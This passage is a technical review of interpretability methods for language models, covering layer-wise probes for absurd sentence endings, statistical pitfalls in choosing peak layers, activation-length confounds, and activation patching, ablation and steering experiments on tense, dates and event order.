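*In Machina N400* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) examines at which layers a language model detects that a sentence has ended absurdly. The study used Phi-2, a left-to-right model with 2.7 billion parameters and 32 layers. Its 1,520 sentences all followed one template, and half ended in a noun that did not fit, as in "The baker near the school bakes sunlight" instead of "bakes bread". These endings are impossible because the noun names something the verb cannot apply to, and none of them involves the order of events.

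At each layer, the researchers rescaled the activations, averaged them across all the tokens in a sentence into a single number, and trained a classifier on that number. Adding the median, variance and two other summary statistics did not reliably help. The classifier did poorly in the lowest third of the network and improved sharply in the middle. Its AUC was reliably above the chance level of 0.5 from layer 18 to layer 30 and peaked at 0.723 at layer 22.

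If an odd ending raises one number by 5 and lowers another by 5, their average stays the same, but an ordinary probe could use either number to detect the ending. The early layers may therefore encode the difference despite their weak results. An ordinary probe reading the last noun could probably do well even at the embedding layer, because words like "moonlight" and "whispers" are almost enough to predict the label by themselves. The cross-validation balanced the two classes but did not keep the test nouns out of the training data, so the probe could have learned a list of odd words.

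Word association could also produce the late rise. "Bakes" and "bread" often occur together, while "bakes" and "sunlight" do not, and a model has to combine the two words before its activations can reflect this. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou did not include a text-only baseline or a comparison with sentence probability. Token counts, another possible cue, varied by one or two per sentence. The researchers considered this negligible, but a sentence like "The baker near the school bakes bread." has only about eight tokens.

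Better materials would separate association from possibility. "The author near the park writes ink" is nonsense made of related words, while "the baker near the school bakes bricks" is possible but unusual. Another option is to use the same words in both sentences. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) does this with 128 pairs, such as one in which the teacher and the laptop swap roles. At the embedding layer, the average over all tokens is the same for both sentences, so any later difference must come from how the model combines the words. A probe could still learn that laptops are implausible subjects. The paper also has 129 pairs in which both nouns are people, such as a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny, but the reversed events are unlikely rather than impossible.

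### Widening and narrowing

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou also measured how many directions the activations spread over. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component, the participation ratio is

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The participation ratio equals k when the variance is spread evenly over k directions, and 1 when it all lies along one. In layers 1 to 6, sentences with odd endings had a higher ratio than normal sentences, by at most 1.9 dimensions. The ratios converged at layer 12, and after that the odd sentences had a slightly lower ratio on average. The researchers suggest that the model first uses more dimensions while it processes the conflict, then represents the error more compactly.

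Word choice may explain the early widening more simply. Sunlight, whispers, gravity and unicorns have little in common, so their word vectors may be more spread out than those of bread, meals and vegetables. That would raise the ratio in the early layers even if the model did not represent any conflict. Averaging word vectors from the embedding layer would be a quick check. The researchers also report no significance test for the difference between the two groups.

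### The comparison with human reading

The study's title refers to the N400, a negative shift in the brain's electrical activity about 400 milliseconds after a person reads an unexpected word. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou note that Phi-2's signal also comes late, and suggest that people and models both evaluate meaning only once they have enough context. They add that similar timing does not imply a similar mechanism.

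Even the similarity in timing is doubtful, because it rests on the flat early part of the curve, which the averaging could have caused. All the sentences were grammatical, so the study cannot show that grammar is processed before meaning. Layers don't correspond to moments in reading, because a person reads one word after another, while every token in the model passes through all 32 layers. The average also mixes the noun with earlier tokens.

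Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, converted the activations at each layer of 21 models into next-word probabilities and tested how well these predicted human reading times and brain responses. Earlier layers best matched how long people first looked at a word. Later layers tended to match the N400 brain response and the time people took to choose between two possible next words.

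That broadly supports linking the N400 to later layers, but the results vary between individual datasets. For one set of N400 recordings, the first fifth of the layers fit best with one method of extracting probabilities, and the last fifth fit best with another. The pattern also did not clearly extend to the P600, a later brain response that Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou mention when interpreting the narrowing. Kuribayashi and colleagues think the amount of context matters, since predictions from early layers resemble simple word-pair statistics and those from later layers draw on more of the text. However, they measured how surprising a word is, and a word can be surprising even when the sentence describes something possible.

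### A peak is not a place of computation

A probe may detect information most accurately at layer 20 even though the model computed it in layer 5, because later layers have made it easier to read or have removed other information that interfered with the probe.

The location of the peak also depends on the measure. Gupta and Shenk found that their probes peaked earlier for explicit time phrases than for implied horizons. They also computed the Fisher ratio, which divides the variance between two classes by the variance within them. The ratio peaked in the first third of the network for both kinds of sentence. But in Qwen3 8B, the most accurate probe for sentences with implied horizons was more than halfway through the network, so neither peak is good evidence of where the model infers the horizon.

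Sometimes a probe is equally accurate at every layer, so there is no peak to interpret. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe was 100 percent accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon 7B, but changing the activations had the largest effect at layer 5. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations for the objects affected the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. Probes could read the count easily in the final layer, but changing those activations there had no effect.

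### Choosing the best layer

The best of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose a probe guesses at random on 100 sentences, half of them impossible. Its accuracy will vary around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 35 independent probes like this would score about 60 percent on average. Probes on neighboring layers are not independent, because each layer builds on the one before, so the real inflation is smaller.

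Choosing the best layer on the test data inflates its peak score by an amount that depends on the data. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models of brain recordings, compared this method with choosing the layer on separate validation data. Using validation data lowered the peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer beat the output layer when chosen on test data but fell behind it when chosen on validation data. For the language models in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the inflation was only 0.001 to 0.019.

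The best layer can also vary with how the data are split. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) repeated the selection on 50 splits and chose layer 30 in 16 of them, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. Reporting "layer 30" without those counts would overstate the precision of the result.

Lee corrected the p-value for the layer-18 peak, but this does not correct the balanced accuracy of 0.79, which is probably a little too high because it is the highest of 35 scores.

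The Phi-2 study used a different correction, which tests whether a run of neighboring layers is longer and stronger than chance would produce. This supports a claim about layers 18 to 30 as a group, but not the claim that the signal starts at layer 18 or peaks at layer 22. The reported p-value, below 0.001, also looks too small. The test simulates chance by flipping the signs of scores, and with five folds of data there are only 2⁵ = 32 ways to flip whole folds, too few to give a p-value that low. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou appear to have flipped layers separately instead, which treats neighboring layers as independent and makes long runs seem rarer than they are.

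It helps to compare any layer curve with one from an untrained copy of the model. In the study of brain recordings, the largest genuine advantage of a middle layer also appeared in the untrained copy, so it came from the architecture rather than training.

### Vector length

Activation vectors usually get longer in later layers, which can look like a change in what they represent. If a layer multiplies every activation by c, variances grow by c² but the sentences keep the same arrangement. Gupta and Shenk saw the spread along their time direction rise sharply near the output, resembling a physical system reaching a critical point. But activation length had grown about a hundredfold, enough to multiply the variance by 10,000. A measure that ignores scale peaked in the middle of the network, and they concluded there was no critical point.

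Activation length can also dominate the results within a single layer. Lee plotted the philosophical sentences along the two directions in which their activations varied most. At layer 12, the first direction accounted for 92.2 percent of the variance and correlated with vector length at 0.99995. After Lee scaled every activation to the same length, the first direction accounted for only 26.1 percent. A search for clusters of paradoxes and contradictions in the original plot would therefore have mostly picked up differences in length.

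This affects the participation ratio too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one direction holds 87 to 93 percent of the variance in layers 3 to 8 of Pythia 160M, compared with 4 to 5 percent in untrained copies. When one direction holds 93 percent of the variance, the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.93², or about 1.16, however varied the sentences are. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou rescale within each layer, which removes growth in vector length from one layer to the next, but not necessarily differences in vector length between sentences.

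A simple check can show whether activation length explains a probe's accuracy. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) trained one probe on the original activations, one on activations scaled to length 1, and one on length alone. The first two were about equally accurate and the third was near chance, so length did not explain those results. Nobody appears to have run all three probes on sentences that violate a prerequisite.

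### Early does not mean lexical, and late does not mean meaning

A single word can convey a lot about time. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) broke a language model's computations into individual features. It found one at layer 4 for the names of contemporary public figures, and by layer 7 one that responds to language about the coronavirus pandemic. The pandemic feature is tied to particular words, but it also reflects when something happened. A model could use such features to detect an anachronism in fairly early layers, so good decoding there does not prove that a probe has found only a superficial cue.

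Late decoding does not prove that a model represents meaning either. In "yesterday, according to everyone in the office, she will leave", the clash is simply between the words "yesterday" and "will". A probe at the full stop can detect it only after attention has brought information about both words to that token, which may take many layers. Probe accuracy would then rise late because of the distance the information had to travel. Probing the activation at "will" as well would help show whether this is the reason.

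### Information can be present long before it controls the output

Factual recall shows this delay clearly. To complete "The capital of France is", a model needs the relation (capital of) and the entity (France). In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) copied the activation at the last token from one prompt into another to test when each begins to control the answer. If an activation from a prompt about the language of France changes "Paris" to "French", it has transferred the relation. If an activation from a prompt about the capital of Japan changes "Paris" to "Tokyo", it has transferred the answer for Japan.

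The table shows the first layer at which copying worked more than 40 percent of the time and still did at the next layer tested. Agarwal tested every second layer, using eight kinds of prompt, including capitals, plurals and past tenses.

| Model | Layers | Relation takes control | Entity takes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
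| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The relation started at an earlier layer than the entity in all four models at every threshold from 20 to 50 percent, but the size of the gap depended on the threshold. In Llama 3 8B, the relation's starting layer ranged from 4 to 14, while the entity's stayed between 18 and 20.

The country named in the prompt affected the answer mainly through its own token in the early and middle layers, and through the last token in the late layers. When Agarwal copied the activation at the word "Japan" into the position of "France" in the early and middle layers, the answer changed in 90 to 100 percent of cases. Copying the last token's activation at those layers changed it in only about 2.4 percent. In the late layers, copying the last token worked in 88 to 97 percent of cases and copying the country's token in 2 to 4 percent, because the model had already moved the relevant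 information from the country's name to the end of the prompt.

In Phi-2, the entity became the dominant influence at layer 24, close to the peak for odd endings at layer 22. This may be a coincidence, because Agarwal changed one token at a time, while Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou averaged over all tokens.

A model asked "Which came first, the meal or the call?" could show the same delay. Its activations at "meal" and "call" might reflect the order of events from an earlier sentence before its activations at the last token do. A probe reading only the last token would then find the order only in later layers, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model works out the order there, when it is only moving the information to the last token. Plotting probe accuracy for every token at every layer would make that mistake less likely.

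## Changing the activations to test what the model uses

A probe shows what information a researcher can read from a model's activations. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers change the activations during a run and check whether the answer changes. They can replace an activation with one from another run (patching), remove all or part of it (ablation), or add a vector to it (steering).

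### Three interventions on one pair of sentences

Suppose a model receives these two prompts:

- She ate before she called. The first thing she did was
- She ate after she called. The first thing she did was

The model should continue the "before" prompt with "eat" and the "after" prompt with "call". The prompts differ in only one word, so their tokens line up.

Researchers usually measure the answer with logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Let

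D = logit("eat") − logit("call").

D is positive when the model favors "eat". Patching then takes three steps:

1. Run the "before" prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the "after" prompt, but replace the activation of one token at one layer with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and compute how much of the "before" answer has come back:

R = (D_patched − D_after) / (D_before − D_after).

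If D is 3 for the "before" prompt, −2 for the "after" prompt and 1 with the patch, then R = (1 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.6, so the patch restores 60 percent of the difference.

Some results are certain in advance. Patching "She" or "ate" gives R = 0 at every layer, because the two runs are identical up to the connective. Patching the connective at the embedding layer gives R = 1, because this has the same effect as changing the word. Patching the last token after the last layer also gives R = 1, because the model computes its answer from that vector alone. The informative results come from patches between these last two cases. For example, a high R at "called" or at the full stop would show that some information about the connective has reached that token.

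A patch that changes the model's answer may carry over just the word "before" rather than the order of events. To test for event order, the researcher can copy an activation from "After she ate, she called" into "She ate after she called". Both sentences contain "after" and mention the eating first, but the events happen in opposite orders. The best place to patch is the full stop, because the model has not yet read the question at that point, so the activation cannot contain the answer. The researcher then asks for both the first thing she did and the last. If the patch carries event order, the first answer should change from "call" to "eat" and the last from "eat" to "call". If it only makes "eat" more likely, only the first answer will change. A patch that changes neither answer is only weak evidence that the activation lacks event order, because later tokens can still draw on the unpatched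 words.

Ablation can set a whole activation to zero or to its average over many sentences. It can also remove a single direction d of length 1:

h′ = h − (h · d) d.

Steering instead adds a direction to the activations, such as the average activation for sentences where the eating came first minus the average for sentences where the calling did. Adding this direction to the "after" run should push the model toward "eat" when the question asks for the first event and away from "eat" when it asks for the last.

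Patching tests whether an activation is enough to change the answer, and ablation tests whether the model can produce the answer without it. The two tests can give different results. If two attention heads carry the same information, patching one may change the answer even though ablating it has no effect.

### Heads that attend to "before" and "after"

In *Temporal Token Matters*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used interventions to study how models answer questions about event order. Models often give contradictory answers when "Is event A before B?" is changed to "Is event A after B?", as Kim and Hwang also reported. Yang and colleagues used a method called path patching to look for the attention heads responsible for the answers.

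Ordinary patching of a head changes everything that later layers compute from it, so the effect may pass through many other heads. Path patching isolates one route, from a sending head to a chosen receiver. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes the procedure and applies it to GPT-2 Small. The researcher first runs the original prompt and a changed one, and saves every head's output. In a third run on the original prompt, every head keeps its original output except the sender, which gets its output from the changed prompt. The researcher saves what now arrives at the receiver. In a final run on the original prompt, only the receiver gets the saved values, and the change in the logit difference measures the importance of that route. If the receiver is the end of the residual stream, this change is the sender's direct effect on the answer.

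Yang and colleagues found that a small number of attention heads were responsible for the models' answers. Some of these heads attend to temporal keywords, and others to delimiters, the marks that separate parts of the text. The team tested the heads by ablating them and by adjusting how strongly they attend to these tokens. Adjusting the attention reliably improved performance, which the team regards as strong evidence that it has found the models' internal logic of temporal ordering.

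The improvement is good evidence that these heads matter, but weaker evidence about how a model determines which event came first. A model that gives too little attention to the word "after" in a question will often answer as if the word were "before". Strengthening that attention would help even if other parts of the model order the events.

### A shortcut or a first step

A head that attends to "before" might be part of a lexical shortcut, but a model also needs to read the keyword to answer these questions correctly.

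| Happened first | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| eating | Did she eat before she called? | yes |
| eating | Did she eat after she called? | no |
| calling | Did she eat before she called? | no |
| calling | Did she eat after she called? | yes |

More consistent answers don't show that a model tracks event order better. A model that ignores the keyword ("before" or "after") gives the same answer to both questions about a story, so its answers always contradict each other. If it instead answers "yes" to every "before" question and "no" to every "after" question, its answers are always consistent, but only half are right.

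A model can get a perfect score on all four rows by using a shortcut. Given the question "Did she eat before she called?", it can answer "yes" if the story uses the same connective as the question and "no" if it doesn't. This rule gives the right answer for "She ate before she called" and "She ate after she called". It fails for "She called after she ate", where the connectives differ but the answer is "yes", so a fair test has to include such rewordings.

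Patching can also distinguish the two possibilities. A researcher can copy a keyword head's output from the "after" question into the "before" question and measure the change in D, now defined as logit("yes") − logit("no"). If later layers combine the keyword with the order of events, D should fall when the eating happened first and rise when the calling happened first. If the head feeds a keyword-only shortcut, D should fall in both cases. The researcher has to analyze the two kinds of story separately, because opposite effects would cancel in an average.

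Keywords can influence the answer in some layers and lose that influence in later ones. Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched each of the 34 tokens in prompts that asked a version of Qwen3 4B to classify something as short-term or long-term. Averaged over 160 pairs, patching the words "short-term or long-term" in layers 12 to 26 affected the answer. From about layer 20, patching the last token had the largest effect. The model seems to get the options from the keywords and then collect the relevant information at the end of the prompt. A similar pattern for "before" would fit the idea of a necessary first step, although these prompts concern time horizons, not the order of events.

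It would also help to know whether a head responds to a specific word or to its meaning. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues found heads that models use to recall facts that change over time. Disabling these heads harmed recall of such facts but left general abilities intact. The heads responded to a year whether it was given as a number or described in words, so they don't depend on digits alone. A similar test for the keyword heads would replace "before" with "prior to" or "preceded".

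### Following tense from one word to another

Tense is easier to trace than event order, because a single word can determine it. After "While the teacher was talking, the student", the next verb should be in the past tense. If "was" is changed to "is", the verb should be in the present tense.

In Pythia 70M, a very small six-layer model, patching the features of sparse autoencoders shows how information about tense gets from the first verb to the second. In the early layers, the features with the largest effect are active at "was". Attention heads in layer 3 then move the information to the last token, where the model chooses a verb. About 1,000 of the 590,000 features are enough to restore the model's normal preference for past-tense verbs when all the others take their values from the "is" prompt.

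This is a clear example of information moving from one token to another, but the information may be only that the word "was" occurred. Some of the important features in the first layer respond only to "was" or "is". The test used just ten pairs of prompts, all built on the same template, so a model could succeed by putting every verb after "was" in the past tense. A prompt such as "While the teacher was talking about a book that she loves, the student" would be a better test, because the nearest verb is in the present tense.

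*The Same But Different* (2024) used path patching on a past-tense task in a model that handles English and Chinese. Two heads in layer 19 had the largest effect. They attend to words associated with the past and lower the logits of present-tense verbs. Several heads in layer 21 strongly raise the logits of both past-tense and present-tense verbs but affect the final choice less, as expected, since raising both forms of a verb equally does not change the difference between their logits.

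A year can set the tense instead of "was", as in the "In [year] there" prompts of *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*. OLMo 2 7B also switched from past to present and future verb forms with other openings, such as "In [year] the choir".

These prompts suit patching because only the year differs. A researcher could copy the activations of "1960" into the run for "2060", one layer at a time, and see at which layers this changes the model's prediction from "will" to "was". In the earliest layers, the patch would have the same effect as replacing the year in the prompt. In later layers, it should stop working once the activations of "there" already contain the necessary information about the year.

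A successful patch could carry either the exact year, 1960, or only the fact that the year is past. Patching from several past years would distinguish the two. Suppose the prompt continues "In 2060 there was a fair, and one year later, in". If the patch carries the exact year, the model should answer "1961" when the donor year is 1960 and "1931" when it is 1930. If it carries only the fact that the year is past, the answer should not depend on which past year was used.

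### A date that a probe can read and a model may not use

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, tested whether a model uses what a probe finds. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the number of days between two dates, such as March 5 and June 10. A linear probe at layer 1 could recover each date's position in the yearly cycle, expressed as a sine and a cosine.

They then searched the same layer for a subspace that affects the answer, using a method called distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS copies part of an activation from one run into another and adjusts which part it copies until the model answers as if the date had changed. Here it looked for a subspace of four dimensions. If the columns of U are four perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, removing it gives

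h′ = h − UUᵀh.

Removing the probe's subspace lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, while removing the DAS subspace lowered it from 42 percent to zero. Removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by about 0.04 points. Fadnavis and colleagues repeated the comparison on two tasks unrelated to time.

| Task | Angle between the subspaces | Points lost without the probe's subspace | Points lost without the DAS subspace |
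|---|---|---|---|
| days between dates | 87.9° | 0.6 | 42 |
| distances on a number line | 88.4° | −6 (accuracy rose) | 20 |
| single-digit addition | 88.1° | 0 | 68 |

Chance would produce angles this close to 90°, as Fadnavis and colleagues point out, and the same was true of the tense and aspect directions. The typical angle between two random four-dimensional subspaces of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is about arccos √(4/2304), or 87.6°. Only the ablations show a difference in effect.

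The probe also worked on Pythia 1.4B with random weights, where it explained 95.6 percent of the variation in dates (R² = 0.956). Because this untrained network had learned nothing about calendars, the probe must have relied on which date tokens were present. Other signs of a date calculation, including the effect of removing the DAS subspace, appeared only as training went on.

Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that the probe's direction plays no part in the model's calculation. The evidence is strong for the directions the probe found, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the day of the year at all, because a model can store the same information in several places.

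Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, illustrates the problem with an activation made of two numbers. Suppose y is 1 if the eating happened first and 0 if the calling did, and the activation contains y twice: h = (y, y). A probe may use only the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y), so the original probe fails, but a new one can still read y perfectly from the second copy. If the model uses the second copy, its answers won't change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need y.

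Jiang found this kind of recovery in small models trained on tasks such as tracking brackets. After a probe's direction was removed, a newly trained probe was as accurate as the old one in every case tested. In one model, the removal reduced accuracy on the task by close to a third, although the information was still there. The size of the drop therefore doesn't prove whether the model needs the information.

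Jiang trains a linear probe, removes its direction from the activations, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats this until no linear probe beats chance. Jiang then compares the effect of removing all those directions with that of removing the same number of random ones. Two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 percent of their accuracy when the probe directions were removed, and less than 3 percent when random directions were removed. On one task, one of these models lost only 0.02 percent of its accuracy when Jiang removed a single direction, but almost all of it when Jiang removed the full set.

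Fadnavis and colleagues tried two stronger removal methods, and neither reduced accuracy. The first was Jiang's repeated procedure, but they limited their comparison to four dimensions, whereas Jiang allowed up to 256 directions in pretrained models. The second was LEACE, which is designed to leave nothing that a linear probe could use. If LEACE worked as intended, the model did not need a linear copy of the date's position on the circle at that layer. It could still have used the names of the months, which don't have to lie on a circle to be useful.

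The DAS result also has a weakness, because a search for the directions that most affect the answer may find ones that the model needs to produce any sensible text. Removing the DAS subspace raised the negative log-probability of the correct answer by 69. Guessing uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a value of about 12.5 per token, or 25 for a two-digit answer, so the damaged model was confidently predicting something other than the correct number of days. At layer 1, the features most closely aligned with the subspace respond to forms of "to be", and suppressing one of them made the model's text less coherent. If the subspace is specific to durations, removing it should leave answers to unrelated questions intact.

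The attention heads provide better evidence of a calculation with dates. Some of them link dates 30 or 61 days apart, about one or two months, and there is no sign of a seven-day pattern. In layers 18 and 19, the feed-forward blocks mainly add information about calendar position, and from layer 20 they mainly add information about duration. The model seems to count in months and then convert the result into days. However, removing the heads raised the negative log-probability by only 0.45, so they explain little of the collapse.

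Dates that a probe can read sometimes affect the model's answer. Tiblias and colleagues reduced accuracy on questions about birthdays by adding noise to the subspace in which dates form a circle. But Gupta and Shenk found that the heads that encode time horizons were mostly not the ones that controlled the output. A probe's accuracy does not predict the result of an intervention, so researchers have to run the intervention for each task.

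### A head that tracks position in the text

Even when an intervention confirms that a model uses a signal, researchers can be wrong about what the signal represents. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and 70B the full text of Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. They then showed the models two 50-word passages and asked which had appeared earlier in the book. They also asked 97 people who had finished the novel within the past month the same kind of question.

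People and models both did better when the passages were farther apart, and the models reached at least 70 percent accuracy on distant pairs. Shuffling the novel in blocks of four sentences destroyed the plot but did not significantly change the models' accuracy, so the models could not have depended mainly on working out what must have happened first.

To find the signal the models used instead, Pink and colleagues gave them a list of 60,000 random nouns. For each attention head, they found the direction in which its output varied most, then tested whether its outputs on other texts, including a transcript from the British Parliament, were arranged along that direction in the order of the text. One head stood out in each model, head 11 in layer 8 of the smaller model and head 21 in layer 14 of the larger one. When a passage from the novel reappears in the question, this head attends to the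 passage's first occurrence and retrieves a signal for its position. A model with random weights showed little of this structure, so the head probably acquires it in training.

Removing that one direction from the head's output at only the two passages in the question cut accuracy by 10 to 15 percent, bringing it close to chance. In the 8B model, no other head had this effect. Amplifying the direction by a factor of 1.75 raised the smaller model's accuracy by up to 9 percent. Smaller experiments found similar heads in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

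Pink and colleagues call the signal temporal because a model processes a text from beginning to end. For sentences about time, the more precise term is mention order, the order in which things appear in the text. A detective novel, for example, explains the murder in its last chapters, although the murder happens near the beginning. The head would place the explanation late because it appears late in the book. The random nouns make this especially clear because they have an order in the text but describe no events.

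A probe for event order could easily detect the position signal by mistake if its training stories are told chronologically. An intervention would not reveal the mistake, because removing the position signal might well lower the model's accuracy on questions about chronological stories. That drop would seem to confirm that the probe had found event order.

Stories with flashbacks can test whether a model relies on where events appear in the text or represents their order separately. A researcher could remove the direction that encodes position and ask the model which of two events happened first in stories that tell the later one first. Accuracy should rise if the model had been relying on position, and stay about the same if it represents event order separately. The attention head might matter less in single sentences, where the relevant words are close together, than in the experiments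 with the novel, which used a text of about 93,000 words or tokens.

### An intervention for the cake sentence

These interventions concern tense, dates, durations and order. None tests whether a model uses a representation of impossibility, though the same methods could. For example, a model should answer "no" to "She ate the cake before she baked it. Could that have happened?" and "yes" when the first sentence is changed to "She baked the cake before she ate it."

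Changing an activation along only one direction would be more informative than copying the whole activation from one sentence into the other, which would also transfer information about the words and their order. One candidate is the improbable–impossible vector of Lepori and colleagues, which they built from sentences unrelated to event order. Removing the difference along this direction at the end of the cake sentence should move the answer toward "yes". Adding it to a strange but possible sentence, such as the one about baking a cake and then burying it, should move the answer toward "no".

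The direction might just make "no" more likely after any sentence. Asking "Is that impossible?" would test for this, because it reverses the correct answers. If the direction represents impossibility, it should make the model more likely to answer "yes" about the buried cake, rather than "no".
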